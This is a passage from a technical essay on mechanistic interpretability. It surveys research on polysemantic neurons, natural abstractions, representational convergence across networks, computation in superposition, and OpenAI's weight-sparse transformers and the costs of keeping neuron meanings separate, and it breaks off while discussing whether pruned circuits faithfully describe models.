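There is some direct evidence that networks form their own categories. *Asking without Telling* (2020) studied the language models BERT and ELMo by training classifiers on yes-or-no questions. Each classifier had to reach its "yes" through one of several subclasses, without being told what the subclasses should be. Some of the resulting subclasses matched familiar categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, were not among the standard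 categories. However, anyone can understand that division once it has been pointed out, so it is a very mild departure from the standard categories.

### Concepts we lack and concepts we cannot have

The third step has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, networks have concepts that we have no words for yet but could learn with enough effort, so reading a network would include spending time studying its concepts. In the strong form, people could never express some of those concepts in human terms, so part of the network would stay unreadable however much effort they made.

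Barez and colleagues note that most work in mechanistic interpretability aims for explanations humans can follow, whether descriptions, plots or lists of words. Even if some of a network's concepts have no natural human description, that does not establish the strong form, because people can learn things they cannot describe. For example, most of us recognise faces we could not describe well enough for a stranger to pick out.

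A study of the chess program AlphaZero is probably the best evidence for the weak form. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in its activation space that might represent concepts behind its choice of moves. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the concept from example positions and the concept was better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions.

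Four players are a small sample, and practice alone may explain some of the improvement. A more serious limitation is that the researchers dropped concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, which probably removed many of those that would have been hardest for people. The study is evidence that experts can learn some machine concepts, but we can infer little from it about how many humans can't learn. It also concerned directions, so it does not show that any single neuron in AlphaZero has one unfamiliar meaning.

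Chris Olah has suggested that the problem may grow as models improve, an idea Evan Hubinger described in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones are harder to understand because their concepts are confused, and models closer to human ability have clear concepts like ours. Beyond that point, concepts may become increasingly alien. This is a conjecture, as nobody had measured the trend. The grandmasters' progress suggests that a superhuman system like AlphaZero can still have some concepts that people can learn, at least if they are already experts.

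### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, predicts the opposite. It combines three claims. First, for most physical systems, only a small summary of the system matters to things far away from it. Second, these summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use. Third, a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same summaries.

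A box of gas illustrates the first claim. The exact positions and speeds of its particles soon become impossible to predict, because small uncertainties grow with every collision. The total energy, the number of particles and the volume stay fixed, so they are nearly all that anyone outside the box can use. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but one needs only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. A network that had to predict gases or gearboxes would benefit from representing the same quantities as we do.

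Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a more precise result about when concepts translate. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's if the variable meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- once one knows the variable, the different parts of the observations are independent of one another;
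- one can work out the variable from any one of those parts.

They also show that nothing weaker gives this guarantee.

Suppose 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias are split into two halves. For someone who knows the bias, seeing the first half does not help to predict the second. Either half also reveals the bias to within a few percentage points. The bias therefore comes close to meeting both conditions, and any agent that predicts the flips well must have something from which the bias could be calculated. If each half contained only one flip, it would reveal little about the bias, so the second condition would fail, and two agents could explain the flips in quite different ways.

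The theorem helps against the strong form only where its assumptions hold. Someone still has to show that the properties networks represent meet the two conditions. The theorem also requires the agents to make the same predictions, but a network that predicts far better than we do may owe its success to variables we don't use in our own predictions, which is the situation Olah had in mind.

Wentworth called the hypothesis an empirical claim and said the tools for testing it did not yet exist. A later review, *Natural Abstractions*, filled in some of the proofs but criticised the research's progress and methods. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that there may be many useful sets of concepts for the same phenomenon, as competing scientific schools suggest. If so, networks could have good concepts that differ from ours.

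### Do networks converge on the same representation?

One can test part of the third claim by comparing networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. They expect this because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

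Huh and colleagues' main measure is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in two networks' activation spaces. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more neighbours in common with each other. When the researchers compared captions with the matching pictures, language models that were better at predicting text also had more neighbours in common with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. They also warn that developers often try to build human-like systems, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

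Several studies from 2026 question these measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some similarity scores rise with network size even for unrelated data. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, found the score $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceeds, and rescaled each real score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$. If $\tau$ is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

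One of the affected scores is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The correction lowered its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

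In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues think the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They linked all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length and found that the trees of better models shared more links. The agreement was weaker when the lengths of the links had to match too. However, such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half its links are local, and the measure is less global than it sounds.

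Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that vision and language models agree only coarsely. In the original sample of 1,024 picture-text pairs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the sample and may not be very similar to it. When they enlarged the sample to 15 million, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Given a picture of a car, a vision model might find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both are sensible ways to sort cars, and the ontology argument depends on this kind of disagreement. But people understand both pose and make, so this too supports only the weak form.

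Agreement may also depend on the layer. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be right, and 0.274 in later layers. They did not correct for width, and untrained models scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so a high score here is poor evidence of shared concepts. Width is less likely to explain the drop between early and late layers, because the averages for both come from the same models.

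Even perfect convergence among networks would not settle whether individual neurons have single meanings. Rotating a layer changes none of these scores, so two networks could match exactly while the neurons in one each represent a single concept and those in the other represent several. Networks could also converge with one another without converging on the concepts people use.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

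Neuroscientists face a similar question about cells that respond to several things, a property they call mixed selectivity. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of pictures. Many cells responded to combinations of the task and the pictures, and these responses were not simply the sum of a response to each.

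Such mixing can help later cells. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and a later cell should fire when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ with a threshold can do this. If a third cell responds to the product $ab$, the later cell can use the sum $a + b - 2ab$, which is 1 when it should fire and 0 otherwise. Rotating $a$ and $b$ would not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Rigotti and colleagues found that the monkeys' neural activity varied along fewer independent dimensions when they made mistakes, as expected if the monkeys relied on this kind of mixing.

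The cell for $ab$ looks mixed to an experimenter who thinks in terms of $a$ and $b$, but it has a single meaning, "both at once", for anyone who counts the combination as a concept. So at least some mixed selectivity depends on the experimenter's list of variables.

Other mixing is harmful however one describes it. Orhan and Ma (2015), in *Neural population coding of multiple stimuli*, analysed cells whose response to two objects is a blend of their responses to each. Suppose two cells respond with $0.6a + 0.4b$ and $0.4a + 0.6b$, plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. To recover $a$, one has to take three times the first response minus twice the second, which raises the noise variance to $13\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for a dedicated cell. The harm depends on what is being recovered, because the total $a + b$ can be read out with variance $2\sigma^2$ whether the cells are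 mixed or dedicated.

### Telling a mismatch from a shared neuron

A neuron with one unfamiliar meaning and a neuron shared by two features can activate on exactly the same inputs, but the rest of the network uses them differently. If the neuron from the first example tracks a single property $g = f_1 + f_2$, later layers should use its activation in the same way whether a cat or a car caused it. If cats and cars share the neuron, later layers will combine it with other neurons to tell the two apart, and will use it for different purposes in each case.

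A neuron may have a single meaning even if the network can distinguish its triggers, since a network may have one neuron for vehicles and others that separate cars from lorries. A better test is to switch the neuron off and compare the effects on each kind of input. If it represents vehicles, the network should get worse at the same things for cars and lorries, such as predicting a road. The network should get worse at different things when cats and cars share a neuron, recognising cats in one case and cars in the other.

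A second test is whether some of the triggers predict the rest. One could show people a few kinds of input that activate the neuron and ask them to pick out activating inputs of a kind they have not seen. If they learn to do this, the neuron probably tracks a real property that they had no word for. If people fail but another network succeeds given the same examples, the property may be one that people find hard to grasp, which would be some evidence for the strong form. If both fail, the triggers are more likely to be an arbitrary collection.

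Retraining gives weaker evidence. An unfamiliar but useful concept should reappear when a network is retrained from new random weights, and should survive in wider networks, whereas chance pairings of unrelated features should not. But Gong and colleagues found that some interference between unrelated features also recurs across models. A wider network may also divide one broad concept into several narrower ones, which would look much like separating unrelated features that had shared a neuron. All these tests are harder to run if a feature follows a curve instead of a single direction, or if the latents researchers extract change from one training run to the next.

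By the first of these standards, the clean car detector that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 is evidence for true sharing, while the "bank" neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa describe fit a mismatch of concepts better.

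## Whether shared neurons let a network compute more, or only store more

How much a network loses by giving unrelated features separate neurons depends on what it gains when they share one. If it gains only storage, it may lose little, because storage doesn't require polysemantic neurons. A transformer can store features along overlapping directions in its residual stream while each neuron elsewhere computes just one thing.

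Giving each neuron a separate meaning limits a network to about one nonlinear function per neuron. If shared neurons can compute many more functions than there are neurons, a network without sharing needs many more neurons to do the same work. Researchers call computing with shared neurons in this way computation in superposition. Like storage in superposition, it relies on few features being present at once.

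In an early example, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its features. A dedicated circuit uses two neurons per feature, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When features were rare, the network shared neurons among them instead. Shi and colleagues describe how the network limited the resulting errors. Where one neuron wrongly raised the output for an unrelated feature, another pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU removed the negative value.

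### Computing every pairwise AND

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how far such sharing can go on a simple task. The input has $d$ features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and the network must determine for every pair whether both are present. This is the logical operation AND. Recognising the phrase "social security", for example, requires an AND of "social" and "security". One neuron can compute it as

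$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i + f_j - 1)$$

which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. A separate neuron for every pair takes $d(d-1)/2$ neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

The shared construction connects each neuron to each feature with probability $q$, and every connection has weight 1. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its features are present. To read the AND of a pair of features, one averages the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

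Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, with $q = 0.1$. Each neuron is connected to about 100 features, so 4,950 pairs of features can make it fire. Any two features share about 100 neurons, and any third feature is connected to about ten of those. If three features are present, the expected readings for a pair are as follows.

| Features present | Expected reading | Correct answer |
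|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair and one other | 1.1 | 1 |
| One member and two others | 0.2 | 0 |
| Three others | 0.03 | 0 |

In the first case, each of the 100 common neurons receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the third feature adds another 1 to about ten of them. In the second case, the one member present only cancels the bias, and each of the other two features adds 1 to about ten neurons. In the last case, a neuron fires only if it is connected to at least two of the three features. A threshold at 1/2 separates the first case from the others, so 10,000 neurons can compute what would otherwise take 499,500, at least on typical inputs.

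The expected readings don't depend on the total number of features. With 10,000 features, the same layer would handle about 50 million pairs with the same average errors. But adding features makes it more likely that some pair shares unusually many neurons with some third feature. Hänni and colleagues required the error to stay below $\varepsilon$ for every pair and every input with at most $k$ features present. For a fixed $k$, a width of order $\log^8 d/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. If the features reach the layer along overlapping directions, Hänni and colleagues give a width of order $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$, times further powers of $\log d$.

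The logarithmic factor is very large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the eighth power of the base-2 logarithm is about 25 billion. With an allowed error of 0.1, the formula then gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair. With natural logarithms, it gives about 130 billion, roughly a quarter of the one-per-pair number. The theorem doesn't specify the formula's constant factor, so we can't tell from it whether the construction saves any neurons at this size. A network that is allowed to fail on a few inputs probably needs far fewer neurons than the formula gives, as in the example with 1,000 features.

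Real networks also have to use the results of one layer in the next, and small errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce the errors. Ignoring logarithms and keeping $k$ fixed, a network of width $m$ can then imitate a circuit of width $m^{1.5}$, made of ANDs and similar operations, on all but a negligible share of inputs. With 10,000 neurons per layer, the network could imitate a circuit 100 times as wide as itself.

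They also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. A researcher who trains a probe on a language model and finds an AND of two features has therefore learned little about which computations the model uses.

### How much a network can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit on such savings. They considered a single network design that can perform any task in a large family, depending on its parameters. In one family, each task is to compute an ordered list of $d'$ ANDs. A design that can compute any such list needs at least about $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$ neurons, whereas storing which of $d'$ features are present takes only about $\log d'$ dimensions if few are present at once.

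The proof counts the possible tasks. Three given ANDs can appear in six orders, and each order is a different task. The same parameters always produce the same outputs, so the design needs at least six parameter settings, and two bits allow only four. In general, $d'$ ANDs have $d'!$ orders, so the parameters must contain at least $\log_2(d'!)$ bits, which is roughly $d' \log_2 d'$. A layer that connects $m$ neurons to $m$ neurons has $m^2$ parameters. If the number of layers and the bits per parameter are fixed, $m^2$ must therefore grow at least as fast as $d' \log d'$.

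For a million outputs, the parameters need about 18.5 million bits. A single layer with one bit per parameter would need about 4,300 neurons to hold that many bits.

This argument has several conditions:

- It applies to a design that can perform every task in the family. A particular list of ANDs may need far fewer neurons.
- The order of the outputs matters. If the network may give them in any order, it needs fewer bits, and the proven minimum is only of order $d'$ when some errors are allowed.
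- The network may make errors on up to half of the test inputs, but those inputs have to be chosen so that each makes a different AND true. On ordinary inputs nearly every AND is false, so a network that always answered "no" would do well.
- The step from bits to neurons fails if the network can become much deeper or store many more bits in each parameter.

The first condition explains why the layer that computes all pairs can be narrower than this limit. The layer computes every AND in a fixed order, so its parameters don't need to specify which ones to compute. The same condition is why the limit doesn't directly apply to a trained language model, which computes one particular function. Adler and Shavit suggest that the limit could apply to the range of functions a language model's architecture can learn, but they haven't proved this.

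They also built a network that comes close to the limit, using about $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$ neurons and making no errors when at most two features are present. For features that appear in only a few of the ANDs, they assign each output a random set of neurons and send both of its inputs to that set. A bias of −1 and an average over the set then give the answer. The width grows with $k$, the number of features present, by a factor of about $k2^k\log d$. For ten features, $k2^k$ alone is 10,240, so, ignoring constants, the network for a million outputs would be wider than one with a neuron for each output.

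### The price of one neuron per output

Giving each of a million outputs its own neuron takes a million neurons. By the calculation above, a network that shares neurons between outputs needs at least 4,300, so separating the outputs could multiply the number of neurons by up to about 230.

But the separated network does not necessarily need many more parameters. A neuron that computes one AND needs only two incoming connections. Specifying two inputs out of a million takes about 40 bits, so a million such neurons need about 40 million bits, roughly twice the minimum of 18.5 million. Sharing can therefore save many neurons but few parameters, as long as the separated network doesn't have to store or multiply by all its zero weights. This also assumes that each input is available on its own, because a neuron needs more connections to read inputs from overlapping directions.

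Adler and Shavit similarly conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) reached the same view in *Circuits in Superposition*, where they asked how many small networks could fit inside a large one. The answer depended on the small networks' total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. They later found errors in some of the mathematics, but say these barely affect the conclusion.

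These results support the view that sharing is a design choice, because they suggest that designers could avoid it by using more neurons with sparser weights. They also weaken one version of the view that networks must share. A layer may be able to store exponentially many features, but in the tasks that Adler and Shavit study, $m$ neurons can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ outputs. For a wide layer, that is still far more than one output per neuron, so a designer who cannot make use of sparse weights would need many more neurons to avoid sharing.

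### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

None of this shows that ordinary training finds shared computation. A series of three papers tested whether it does, using one small task, and Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 input features. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The obvious solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. Outputting zero for a feature gives an average squared error of 1/6 when that feature is present, so ignoring half the features gives an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower, which suggested that its 50 neurons were computing more than 50 functions. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended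 less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the network's design. The network first wrote the 100 inputs into 1,000 dimensions along random directions. It then added the neurons' results to a copy of the input, as a transformer's residual stream does. The target for each feature was $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, so the copy was meant to supply $x_i$ and the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. But the random directions overlapped slightly, with inner products of around 0.03, so the copy also added a little of every other input to each output. The neurons had to correct this, which means that their actual target was

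$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the corrections.

The extra demand probably lowers the loss because a neuron shared by several features always leaks some of one feature into the outputs for the others. When the target also contains leaks, the network can arrange its own to match them. The trained weights fit this explanation, since their combined effect was strongly correlated with the entries of $M$.

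When Bhagat and colleagues removed $M$ from the target, the network no longer did better than the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When they replaced $M$ with random matrices, the advantage grew with the size of the matrices' entries up to about 0.03. To test whether the mixing only helped training find a good solution that would also work without it, they took a network trained with mixing and kept training it on the clean target. Its loss immediately rose to that of the obvious solution.

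Shi and colleagues point out that these results come from single training runs. A network that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from $M$ alone also failed to match the trained network's loss, so part of the mechanism is still unexplained. But the advantage that had suggested shared computation clearly depended on the mixing.

### A different loss produces real sharing

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the copy of the input, so the target was exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. On average, two of the 100 features were present. The network computed half of the functions almost perfectly when trained on squared error, but did not compute the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well.

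To see why sharing neurons doesn't lower the squared error here, consider the 100 inputs in which one feature is 1 and the others are 0. The correct answers form a 100-by-100 table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each of the network's answers is a weighted sum of 50 fixed lists of numbers, one for each neuron, so the table of its answers has rank at most 50. The squared errors in any such table add up to at least 50. A network that computes half the functions and drops the rest has a total squared error of exactly 50, so no shared arrangement can do better on these inputs.

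Raising errors to the fourth power makes one large error much worse than many small ones. When a feature is present, the network trained on this loss outputs about 0.81 of the right value. Because the network has only 50 neurons, its other 99 outputs must then typically be wrong by about 0.08 or more. The squared errors for one input therefore add up to at least 0.69, compared with an average of 0.5 for dropping half the functions. But the fourth powers of the errors can add up to as little as 0.006, compared with the same 0.5. In the experiment, dropping half the functions gave a loss 28 times that of the trained network.

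Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does this. Each feature has large positive weights to between five and seven neurons, and small negative weights to the others. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. In one test, they moved the activations produced by one feature onto another feature's neurons. The strongest output was then always the second feature's, so the network identifies a feature by which neurons fire.

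They then replaced all the large weights with one number and all the small ones with another, and set the output weights by a formula with a single adjustable scale. The loss rose by only 13%. It rose by about as much, 12%, when they replaced the network's pattern of connections with a random one whose overlaps they had evened out. So some neurons have to be shared to compute all 100 functions, but which features share a neuron hardly matters, and people who read meaning into a particular mixture in such a network would be misled.

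Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, produced sharing, so the effect isn't specific to the fourth power. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó found the same contrast between squared and fourth-power loss in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), using networks with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features. They measured how many features can be present at once while a linear readout is still guaranteed to detect the worst-placed one. Under squared error, the guarantee failed with two features present. Under the fourth power, it held for up to four features with 50 neurons and up to ten with 400. With random untrained directions, it held for up to three and eight, so training added only a little.

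### When training shares its computing neurons

Training with squared error can also lead to shared computation. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, three of which were present at a time. The networks learned a circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output, unlike the construction by Hänni and colleagues, where most connections are absent.

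Each neuron's weights had one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, some neurons have positive weights on both, some have negative weights on both, and the rest have one of each. Suppose the bias is 0.05. If both inputs are present, only the neurons with two positive weights fire, with an output of 0.25. If only one input is present, these neurons output 0.15, but so do those with a positive weight on that input and a negative weight on the other. The readout subtracts the second group's output from the first's, which leaves zero. Other inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it.

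Newgas found this sharing even in a network with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own neuron and compute every answer perfectly. This is evidence that some sharing in computation is an accident of training. Newgas suggests that weight decay contributes, because it penalises a few large weights more than many small ones. With ten or more inputs present, though, training tended towards cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

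Squared error probably produced sharing here, and not in the network with 100 functions, because Newgas weighted the errors. With three inputs present, only three pairs have a true AND, while 4,656 pairs have neither member present. Newgas gave the two groups equal total weight, so an error on a true AND counted about 1,550 times as much as an error on one of the 4,656 others. Many small false readings therefore added little to the loss. The fourth-power loss has a similar effect, and in the absolute-value network the final ReLU could remove false readings. Training seems to produce shared computing neurons when missing a function raises the loss much more than many small errors do, or when a later step can remove those errors.

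Sparse shared codes also appear in a network trained on a different task. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small network to output which few items of a large vocabulary were active. The network assigned each item a small set of neurons, much as the network trained on the fourth power did. Gibson cautions that the explanation of the mechanism is incomplete and that a toy network isn't direct evidence of what larger models do.

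Language models plausibly meet both conditions. Their later layers contain nonlinear functions that could remove small errors, and ignoring half of the useful functions could greatly increase their training loss. That loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next token, so it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found also look somewhat like the AND construction, because it takes three of them together to isolate the phrase. But Hänni and colleagues expect a network that relies heavily on superposition to spread most features over many more than three neurons. To show that a language model computes in superposition, researchers would also need to find more functions than neurons in a layer and show that later layers use them.

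## What separate meanings cost in language models trained with sparse weights

In theory, a network can avoid using the same neuron for several meanings if it has many more neurons and gives each one only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models this way at OpenAI. They estimated that the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary (dense) models of similar ability. This is probably the most direct measurement of how much extra computation a language model needs to keep meanings separate, though it is less clear how separate the meanings became.

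### Training with most weights at zero

In a dense transformer, every neuron connects to every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues allowed only a small share of weights to be nonzero, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough. They began training with all weights allowed to be nonzero, then steadily lowered the number allowed over the first half of the run.

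This lets researchers widen a model without adding nonzero weights, as Kong and colleagues did by splitting neurons. A neuron with only a few connections also can't easily take part in many unrelated computations. According to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, another reason for the method is that it guarantees there are no "interference weights", the many small connections that exist only because features overlap.

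Sparse weights also let the coordinates of the residual stream, called channels, have meanings of their own, as neurons can. In a dense model, channels have no special meaning because one can rotate them freely. In a sparse model, a rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero and exceed the limit on nonzero weights.

Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code written by versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple. In their main comparison, the models had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of roughly ten million to a billion. They also limited activations so that, in most places in the model, only about a quarter of the values could be nonzero.

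### Measuring interpretability by circuit size

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some code, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes and the nonzero weights between them, which are called edges. The nodes are neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

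To find a circuit, the researchers learned an on/off switch for every node. A switched-off node always outputs its average over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. The search minimised the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node left on. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A model's interpretability score is the number of edges in its circuits, averaged over the tasks.

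The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the circuit for a task, the model's performance on that task collapsed.

However, counting edges favours sparse models. If 100 nodes feed into another 100, a dense model has 10,000 edges between them, while a model with 1% of its weights nonzero has only about 100. The sparse circuit is easier to read, but its neurons needn't be any more specialised. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a replication, avoids this problem by counting nodes. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

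The dense models used as a baseline may also contain smaller circuits that a different method would find. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary neurons describe the computation of dense models about as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do.

### How a sparse model closes a string

The clearest circuit decides whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. It works as follows:

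1. An opening double quote activates residual channel 207, and an opening single quote activates channel 205.
2. In the first layer, neuron 863 reads channel 207 and detects double quotes. Neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and detects single quotes.
3. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 becomes positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
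4. An attention head in layer 10 then moves this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens that match best. Here the key comes from channel 985, so the head attends to the opening quote. The value comes from channel 460.
5. The head writes the value to channel 83. A positive value makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative one a single quote.

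The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two edges lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, and the other three connect the key, the value and the output.

Gao and colleagues treat the query as constant, and they also tested this simplification on ordinary code. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant keeps about four-fifths of the query's contribution.

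The two neurons, the attention channel that compares queries with keys, and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The model uses only nine of them to close strings, and studying that task alone can't show what the other 32 do.

Other circuits are less self-contained. In one task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or two if the list is nested. One attention head averages an open-bracket detector over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. A simplified description of this circuit has four edges, but the six channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out 59 other channels and neurons with 1,217 more edges.

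Even so, the simplified description predicted some of the model's mistakes. In a long list, the opening brackets are a smaller share of the text, so the average should fall and the model should stop treating the list as nested. The full model failed on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, making the sparse model treat a flat list as nested.

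### How the trade-off changes with size

If the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer nonzero ones makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduces both circuit size and loss. In a wider model, there are more possible places for the connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. This fits the view that a model with enough neurons can keep meanings separate without losing much performance, although on current hardware each additional zero weight also takes computation.

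By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. In a LessWrong post about the work, Leo Gao (2025) says it will probably never be possible to train frontier models this way. He hopes to build one fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and learn from it how more capable models work.

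### Which costs better hardware would remove

Gao and colleagues' estimate of 100 to 1,000 times covers training and running a model combined. They do not divide it between causes, but simple arithmetic gives a rough breakdown.

Much of the extra computation probably goes to multiplying by zero. The fastest units in a graphics chip, called tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers and can't skip scattered zeros. They do 1,000 multiplications for every useful one if one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and 100 if one in 100 is. This range matches the estimate, as one would expect if a sparse model needed about as many nonzero weights as an equally capable dense model has in total, although other inefficiencies also contribute.

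The chip's other units can skip zeros, but they are much slower. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores. With one weight in 1,000 nonzero, skipping zeros could therefore make a multiplication about 60 times faster, rather than 1,000. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the slower units were the better choice only when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero. Tensor cores can also skip zeros if every group of four weights contains two, but this at most doubles their speed.

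A chip designed for sparse weights could reduce the efficiency penalty but not eliminate it. Scattered weights require wiring that can carry any number to any multiplier, and this wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones, even on ideal hardware.

The training method also limits how much time sparse weights can save. For each layer, a training step involves three matrix multiplications of about the same size. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to earlier layers, and the third works out how each weight should change. Sparse weights reduce the computation in the first two. The third multiplies two dense matrices, because any weight that is now zero might need to become nonzero. A step would therefore be at most three times faster even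 if the first two took no time.

Starting with dense weights and gradually making them sparse also takes a lot of compute. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100% to almost zero over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run, so skipping zeros perfectly would reduce compute by at most a factor of four.

Gao and colleagues think both problems are solvable. One could approximate the third multiplication or do it less often. Some of their experiments also reached a similar loss when the number of nonzero weights fell much faster. Many neurons stop firing during training, which better methods might prevent. But until someone solves these problems, better hardware would help with running a sparse model far more than with training one.

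### Do the pruned circuits describe the model?

A small circuit may do a task differently from the full model. Drori tested this on two-layer sparse models trained on simple stories, using nearly the same method as Gao and colleagues. The main difference was that Drori set the nodes that the search switched off to zero instead of their average output, because this usually gave smaller circuits.

In the first test, Drori invented a nonsense task. After an opening such as "when leo went to the woods," the right next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The full model presumably never learned this task, so the search must have built the circuit from parts that normally do other things. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

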